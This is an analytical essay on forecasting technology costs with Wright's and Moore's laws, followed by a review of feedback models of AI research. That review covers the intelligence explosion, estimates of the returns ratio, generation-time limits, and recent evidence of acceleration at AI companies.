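In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues used a version of Wright's law with similar random shocks. They tested it on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For the first three, most later costs fell within the model's 95 per cent ranges. However, the researchers gave the model the amount of each technology that was later deployed. Their test therefore shows that costs are predictable when deployment is known, but a forecaster would also have to predict deployment.

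The models that governments had been using did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, but costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Many of these models set a floor on costs, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. Modellers had little evidence for these floors, just as the early stages of a logistic curve give an analyst little evidence of its ceiling.

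Way and colleagues forecast that solar electricity will cost between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the world replaces fossil fuels quickly. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) gives a global average of $44 for solar in 2025, the same as in 2024. The average cost of onshore wind fell to $33 and that of offshore wind to $78.

According to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), the cost of installing solar plants fell by more than 10 per cent in 2024, but the cost of their electricity rose by 0.6 per cent, partly because of financing costs and how much the plants produced. A forecast that solar costs would fall that year could therefore be judged right or wrong if it didn't specify which cost it meant.

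Battery prices are still falling, but more slowly. McKerracher, of the research firm BloombergNEF, reports that the average price of a battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. That is about 16 per cent a year, but the fall in 2025 was only 8 per cent. EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reported that BloombergNEF expected a further fall of 3 per cent in 2026, to $105. Prices vary widely around the average. ESS News' *BNEF* puts packs for stationary storage at $70, 45 per cent less than a year earlier.

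Solar panel prices rose by about 9 per cent in 2025, after China regulated its market. Wright's law would have predicted a fall of about 10 per cent, given that year's 29 per cent growth in cumulative shipments and the 26 per cent learning rate that ITRPV finds for 1976 to 2025. The difference between the predicted and actual price changes is about 1.3 times the typical yearly shock in Farmer and Lafond's data, which is too small to justify abandoning the law.

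Yearly shipments of solar panels hardly grew in 2025 after decades of rapid growth, which could eventually help researchers test whether Wright's law or Moore's law forecasts prices better. If shipments stay at 706 gigawatts a year, cumulative shipments will be 3.2 times as large by the end of 2035. Wright's law then gives a price of about $0.054 per watt, while Moore's law with Farmer and Lafond's drift gives $0.033. These forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6, but the typical error over ten years is a factor of about 2. Solar panels alone are therefore unlikely to show which law is more accurate, and researchers would need data on many technologies whose production had slowed.

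### Did information technology improve faster than exponentially?

Moore's law may hold only for a few decades at a time. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six trends in data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which began in the nineteenth century. They rejected exponential growth for all six, but could not reject growth whose doubling times keep shrinking.

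Wright's law can produce such growth if demand responds strongly enough to price. Suppose that a 1 per cent price cut raises yearly sales by ε per cent. Yearly sales are the rate at which cumulative production x grows, so

dx/dt is proportional to cost^(−ε), and therefore to x^(wε).

This is the growth equation with B = wε − 1. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, B is positive only if ε exceeds 3.1. Few products can keep attracting new buyers at that rate, and Way and colleagues note that the deployment of successful technologies usually follows an S-curve. If ε is lower, production grows more slowly than exponentially unless something else raises demand.

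The 2011 result doesn't show that improvement accelerated continuously, because a single jump could also lead a test to reject one exponential trend, as with Kremer's population data. Computing had such a jump in the 1940s, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical calculators.

It is also unclear whether the acceleration has persisted. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of hard-disk storage fell by about 44 per cent a year, but it has fallen much more slowly since about 2010. Processor clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s. Other measures, including those for AI systems, have improved faster, so the answer depends on the measure. A fair test would extend the same six series to 2026 instead of choosing whichever measure is now growing fastest.

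### Why singularity dates are harder to score

Farmer and Lafond compared their first formula with 6,391 forecast errors and found that it underestimated them. Nobody can check the error margins of singularity forecasts in this way. Von Foerster and Roodman both gave margins, but each predicted a single singularity and had only one world to study. In growth theory, Kremer's separated regions are the closest thing to a set of parallel cases.

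Cost forecasts can also be checked sooner than forecasts of a singularity. Someone who forecasts the cost of 50 technologies can compare all 50 forecasts with actual costs after a year, in dollars per unit, and correct the method before making longer forecasts. In contrast, growth towards a singularity may hardly differ from exponential growth over a few years.

Cost forecasts also support the reply to Popper that a rate of progress can be predictable even when the discoveries behind it are not. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts used no information about how engineers would improve solar cells or memory chips, but they did assume that progress would continue at roughly its past pace, with shocks of ordinary size. A singularity forecast requires the pace to rise far beyond anything in the data, so no record of past errors can show how accurate it is likely to be.

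### Which technologies the data leave out

The measured errors apply to technologies already known to be improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, maize and nuclear power. They chose which to remove using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Way and colleagues write that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant, and one of their examples is carbon capture, which has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use.

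The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since chemicals and metals account for 39 of the 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the first oil shock raised the cost of making plastics and fertilisers. Many of these records cover the same years of cheap energy and growing demand, so their errors are not independent. Changes in quality are another problem, since a television set today is a very different product from one sold decades ago.

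Trends can also break. The cost of building coal power plants fell for much of the twentieth century but began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond reply that their data contain several such breaks, so the measured errors already reflect them. This is a good answer for breaks of the usual size and frequency, but not for kinds of break that the data don't contain.

Nuclear power is the clearest example of how selecting only improving technologies can make forecast errors look too small. For several decades, experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. A forecaster who shared their optimism would have included nuclear power among the improving technologies, and error bands estimated from the other 53 would have been far too narrow for it.

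## Feedback models of AI research

Cost forecasts assume that a technology will keep improving at roughly its past pace. Models of AI research describe how that pace could change if AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good raised this possibility in 1965, arguing that if designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at such tasks could design an even better one, and so on. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

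Ord describes a simple version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AI researchers running on those computers take over. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, and it reaches a singularity after four years. Unlike current models, Solomonoff's version leaves out the increasing effort that engineers have needed for each doubling.

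### The standard model

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let E be the research effort spent on improving it. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) E^λ. Doubling the research effort multiplies this rate by 2^λ. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides the rate by 2^β, because the easier ideas have already been found. The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 for technology in general.

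While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, E becomes proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting E = kA gives

dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ.

This is the growth equation with B = λ − β, and AI researchers take the place of people in Kremer's model. The returns ratio is r = λ/β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because research effort increases, and divides it by 2^β because ideas become harder to find. If r is above 1, the first effect is larger and growth accelerates towards a singularity. If r is below 1, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

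### Where estimates of the returns ratio come from

Economists can estimate r from periods of steady progress. The growth rate A^(−β) E^λ stays constant only if β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. So r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), they showed that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This finding is compatible with an intelligence explosion because it implies a high returns ratio. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades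 or so, which makes r nearly 5. Ideas getting harder to find means that β is above 0, but it doesn't settle whether r is above 1.

The estimates for AI software are lower. In September 2026, Alan Chan and colleagues published a working paper on automating AI research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that paper's central values as 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39 and B is 0.39. Each doubling of A then takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months and make the software 512 times as good. The infinite series of doublings would take 19 months.

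One estimate that Chan and colleagues cite gives a 90 per cent range for r from 0.73 to 2.09. With β at 1.01, the lower end means that each doubling takes 21 per cent longer than the last, so growth slows and there is no explosion. At the upper end, each doubling takes less than half as long as the last, and a singularity follows in about eight months. Li and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to this range, which gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to the singularity is about 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years. The average wait is infinite, because values of r just above 1 lead to extremely long waits.

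The central value of λ is also surprisingly high. In Jones's model λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is at most 1 and β is 1.01, r can't exceed 0.99 and there would be no acceleration. A λ above 1 might still make sense if better software makes AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous. But then the forecast of an explosion depends on an effect that can't be measured well from the history of human research.

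It is also unclear which effort to count. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. An estimate of r that credits all this progress to people inventing algorithms would overstate how productive their work was. The split may be different at the scale of the largest models.

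### What an infinite growth rate requires

Ord asks which feedback laws produce a singularity if we drop the assumption that progress depends on a power of A. Suppose dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive. Raising A by a small amount dA then takes a time dA/f(A), and adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to infinity.

If the integral is finite, A becomes infinite at t*. This happens for f(A) = A^(1+B) whenever B is above 0. For f(A) = A log A, which gives doubly exponential growth, the integral up to A grows like log(log A). This value is only about 5.4 when A is 10^100, but it has no upper limit, so A stays finite at every finite time.

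Ord suggests how such a law could arise. If there are A researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another, total progress is proportional to A log A. He admits that this case is narrow and that harder ideas or duplicated work could easily make total progress rise more slowly with A.

Ord's more important argument is about the length of the feedback loop. An improvement affects the next round of research only after someone has built and trained a system that includes it. Ord calls this delay the generation time. If A starts at 1 and follows the continuous equation dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If A instead grows in yearly rounds, each adding A² to A, it is only 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but A always stays finite because any finite period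 contains finitely many rounds and each adds a finite amount.

A singularity therefore requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. They would fit if each round were half as long as the one before, but not if the rounds lasted 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on. If infinitely many rounds fit, adding the same small amount to A in each one is enough to make A infinite.

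Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades. He expects the feedback loop to speed up until each cycle reaches some minimum length. After that, growth would continue at a fast exponential rate until it neared a ceiling.

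Li and colleagues also found that the singularity disappears in a version of the standard model where new software takes a fixed time to deploy, however short the delay. But with r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that was 100 times as good as today's would be 10,000 times as good about six months later, and 100 million times as good six months after that. Ord's argument is mathematically convincing, but it gives little reassurance about the speed of progress. As he points out, even research that ran only ten times as fast would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

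### When improvements arrive at random

The standard model gives a single date for a singularity because it treats progress as smooth. Li and colleagues assume instead that separate improvements arrive at random, each multiplying A by the same factor. The average wait for the next improvement shrinks in proportion to A^(−B). Whether a singularity occurs still depends only on whether r is above 1, but the random arrivals produce a range of possible dates.

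The width of the range depends on the size of the improvements. The table uses B = 0.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. All times are in months.

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Mean time to singularity | 5–95% range | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Mean time left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
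| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

With many small improvements, lucky and unlucky waits average out. With a few large ones, a single slow breakthrough can delay everything.

As the date approaches, the forecast's absolute uncertainty shrinks but its relative uncertainty stays the same, because after each improvement the process is a faster copy of what it was before. Suppose improvements are doublings and the next one should take a month on average. The mean time left is then 4.2 months, with a range of 2.1 to 7.1 months. When the next doubling should take a week, the mean is 4.2 weeks, with a range of 2.1 to 7.1 weeks. In both cases the top of the range is more than three times the bottom, even if the forecaster knows r exactly.

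To be 95 per cent sure of finishing a twelve-month response before the singularity, a government would have to begin while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. The process in the table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a government that began responding at the start would be less than 95 per cent sure of finishing in time.

The table's last two columns concern detection. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement and must decide whether they are arriving at a steady rate or an accelerating one, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. For small improvements, the number she needs to see is approximately

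n = (12 z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = B ln(1 + h).

Here h is the fractional size of each improvement, ℓ is how much each one raises the logarithm of the arrival rate, and z is 1.645 for a 5 per cent error. The numerator is then 3.19. For improvements of 10 per cent each, ℓ = 0.39 × 0.0953 = 0.0372 and n = 3.19/0.111 ≈ 29. For improvements of 1 per cent each, ℓ = 0.00388 and n ≈ 129. The exact calculation adds one in each case, which gives the table's 30 and 130.

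She needs to see so many waits because random waits vary about as much as their average length, so a few short ones could easily be chance. With 10 per cent improvements, the average wait has to fall to about a third of its original length before she can be confident that waits are getting shorter. By then the software is 17 times as good and two-thirds of the expected time has passed.

Real observers have much less information than this one, who knows the original arrival rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that she would need about 1.6 times as many improvements if she also had to estimate the original rate. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough. Outsiders see only a new model every few months, containing an unknown number of improvements.

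### A direct test of the exponent

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes estimating the strength of the feedback from measurements of capability. If dI/dt = a I^p, where I is measured capability, then p is the slope of log(dI/dt) plotted against log I. This p equals 1 + B, so its critical value is 1. For example, if a system's capability rises by 10 units a year at a level of 100 and by 26 units a year at a level of 200, then p is ln 2.6 / ln 2, or about 1.38, and capability would become infinite in finite time if the same law continued to hold.

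This has the form of a good test, because a slope reliably below 1 would count against an explosion. But the result depends on the scale used to measure capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. If the index rose by 10 points a year at 130 and by 20 points a year at 150, p would be 4.8. Subtracting 125 from every score would keep the models in the same order and the same distances apart, but p would fall to 0.43, which no longer implies an explosion.

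Ord's example shows that the estimate depends on how one rescales the underlying results, though Jafari and colleagues, who choose a standard scale, maintain that it doesn't. If A grows exponentially, p is 1, but if we measure the same progress by log A, growth is linear and p is 0. The test makes sense only for a quantity with a natural zero and unit, such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

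Even with a perfect scale, companies' growing spending on computing power can raise dI/dt without any feedback, so the analyst has to hold resources fixed or subtract their effect. A slope measured over a short stretch also can't show what happens later, because Ord's integral depends on the whole curve up to infinity. A slope above 1 is therefore evidence that the feedback is strong at present, but not that a singularity is coming.

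### The acceleration in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict OpenAI's own computer code after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step.

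METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the results for the 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it. Under the usual scaling laws, researchers would have expected a slowdown.

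A feedback model predicts an acceleration like this, but clearing a backlog would also look like this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. OpenAI could then also use computing power that had been available for some time.

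A rough calculation supports gw. Suppose OpenAI's research had lowered loss by a steady 0.045 a year, but two years of it didn't reach any finished model until 2026. In the roughly four years before the break, only two years' worth of that progress would have appeared in finished models, an average of 0.0225 a year. In the nine months after the break, the backlog of 0.09 plus nine months of ordinary progress would have lowered loss by about 0.12. The fitted line falls by 0.117 in nine months, so research at a constant pace, with one delay, could produce the sevenfold change.

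This gives the two explanations different predictions, though it doesn't show that the backlog is the true one. If the backlog caused the break, loss should go back to falling by about 0.045 a year once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI researchers are responsible and r is above 1, loss should keep falling at the new pace or faster. Another year of models would probably be enough to tell which is right, if OpenAI also published how much computing power went into each one, since extra computing power lowers loss too.

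Loss also misses much of recent progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among models anyone can download, those with equal perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best of them. So feedback that worked mainly through reinforcement learning would hardly appear in a loss curve.

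### One acceleration or several?

Capability indexes include both stages of training, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has already run a proper hindcast on them. It compared eight curves, including a hyperbola with a singularity, on four measures of progress and scored each curve by how well it predicted the following six months.

Three of the four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, showed clear acceleration. Two straight lines described those three best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

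This looks more like a single change of method than self-reinforcing growth, since the improvement within each group was steady. The result isn't decisive, because several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well on some measures. All three measures that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

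The strongest case for feedback comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that METR measured the speed-up with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The public version of the investigation omits METR's reasons for crediting AI and most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can partly check the speed-up but not its cause.

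In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the internal index contains more programming and other multi-step tasks than Epoch's public index, where mathematics has more influence at the top. If so, the internal index measures the skills most relevant to AI research, but it would also rise faster if Anthropic had simply trained harder on those skills.

A single jump can explain much of the pattern. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that the data fit a sudden improvement with the first of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but if AI assistance caused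 Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time, unless its researchers had much less help from AI. Perhaps Anthropic just began large-scale reinforcement learning later.

One reply is that, in the standard model with β near 1, each doubling of software roughly halves the growth rate unless effort rises. A one-off boost that doubled the pace of progress would therefore wear off by the time the software was twice as good as the old trend implied. Anthropic has kept up the faster pace for a year, so on this model some input to research must have kept growing, and help from AI is an obvious candidate. This argument has some force, but reinforcement learning may have opened up a new supply of easy ideas, which could keep progress fast until they ran out. More spending on computing power would have the same effect.

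The public data therefore show that progress has accelerated, but they can't yet show whether the cause is feedback, investment or a change of method. A growth rate that keeps rising would be much better evidence of feedback than one that rose once. If AI research were fully automated, the growth rate should more than triple within a year under Chan and colleagues' central values. Nobody claims that AI already does all the research, so the effect so far should be weaker, but it should still appear as successive increases in the growth rate at the same company without a matching increase in computing power.

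### Computing power, experiments and physical limits

The most common objection to the standard model is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI can multiply the number of researchers much faster than companies can build data centres. Cotra estimates how much labour would have to increase at Anthropic for overall progress to double. Because progress combines better software with more computing power, software must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 times because ideas have become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

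The same reasoning can reverse the prediction of an explosion. Suppose Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 covers labour and experiments together, each with half the weight, and the supply of experiments is fixed. Only labour then grows with A, so the effective λ is 0.70, r is 0.69, and each doubling of A takes about 24 per cent longer than the last.

A defender can answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If models need half as much computing power to train, the same data centre can run twice as many trials, and the full 1.40 applies again. This answer depends on researchers being able to tell from small experiments which ideas will also succeed in the largest models. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. This supports the defender, though a bottleneck would be hard to notice while the company is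 still adding computing power.

Another objection is that benchmarks exaggerate how much research AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that benchmark scores suggest AI can complete with the length OpenAI and Google measure in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measurements and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would only delay an explosion, because it changes k in E = kA but not the exponent. But Naam also found that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If useful research effort grows more slowly than measured capability, the effective λ is lower and r may be below 1.

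Companies can also choose to change the exponent. Li and colleagues consider AI researchers who spend part of their time on something other than making AI more capable, such as safety. Keeping that share of time constant only postpones the singularity, but increasing it as software improves can prevent it. With the central values, growth becomes only exponential if the share rises to 47 per cent when software is ten times as good as today's and to 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as good.

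Physical limits are the surest objection to infinite growth, but they are only a weak objection to rapid growth. Jafari and colleagues derive limits from power supplies, memory and the speed at which chips can exchange data. The most basic is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, a data centre that uses a gigawatt can't erase more than about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second, whatever its design. Present chips use thousands of times more energy per operation than this minimum, so the limit still allows much more growth in computing.

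Lower ceilings may limit progress sooner. Ord lists several, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do and the lack of training data on subjects that people rarely write about. The forecast depends on how far away the nearest ceiling is, and nobody has a good estimate of that. On Chan and colleagues' central path, a ceiling at ten times today's software quality would end the explosion within a year, after little more than three doublings. A ceiling at a thousand times today's quality would leave most of the first nine doublings unaffected.
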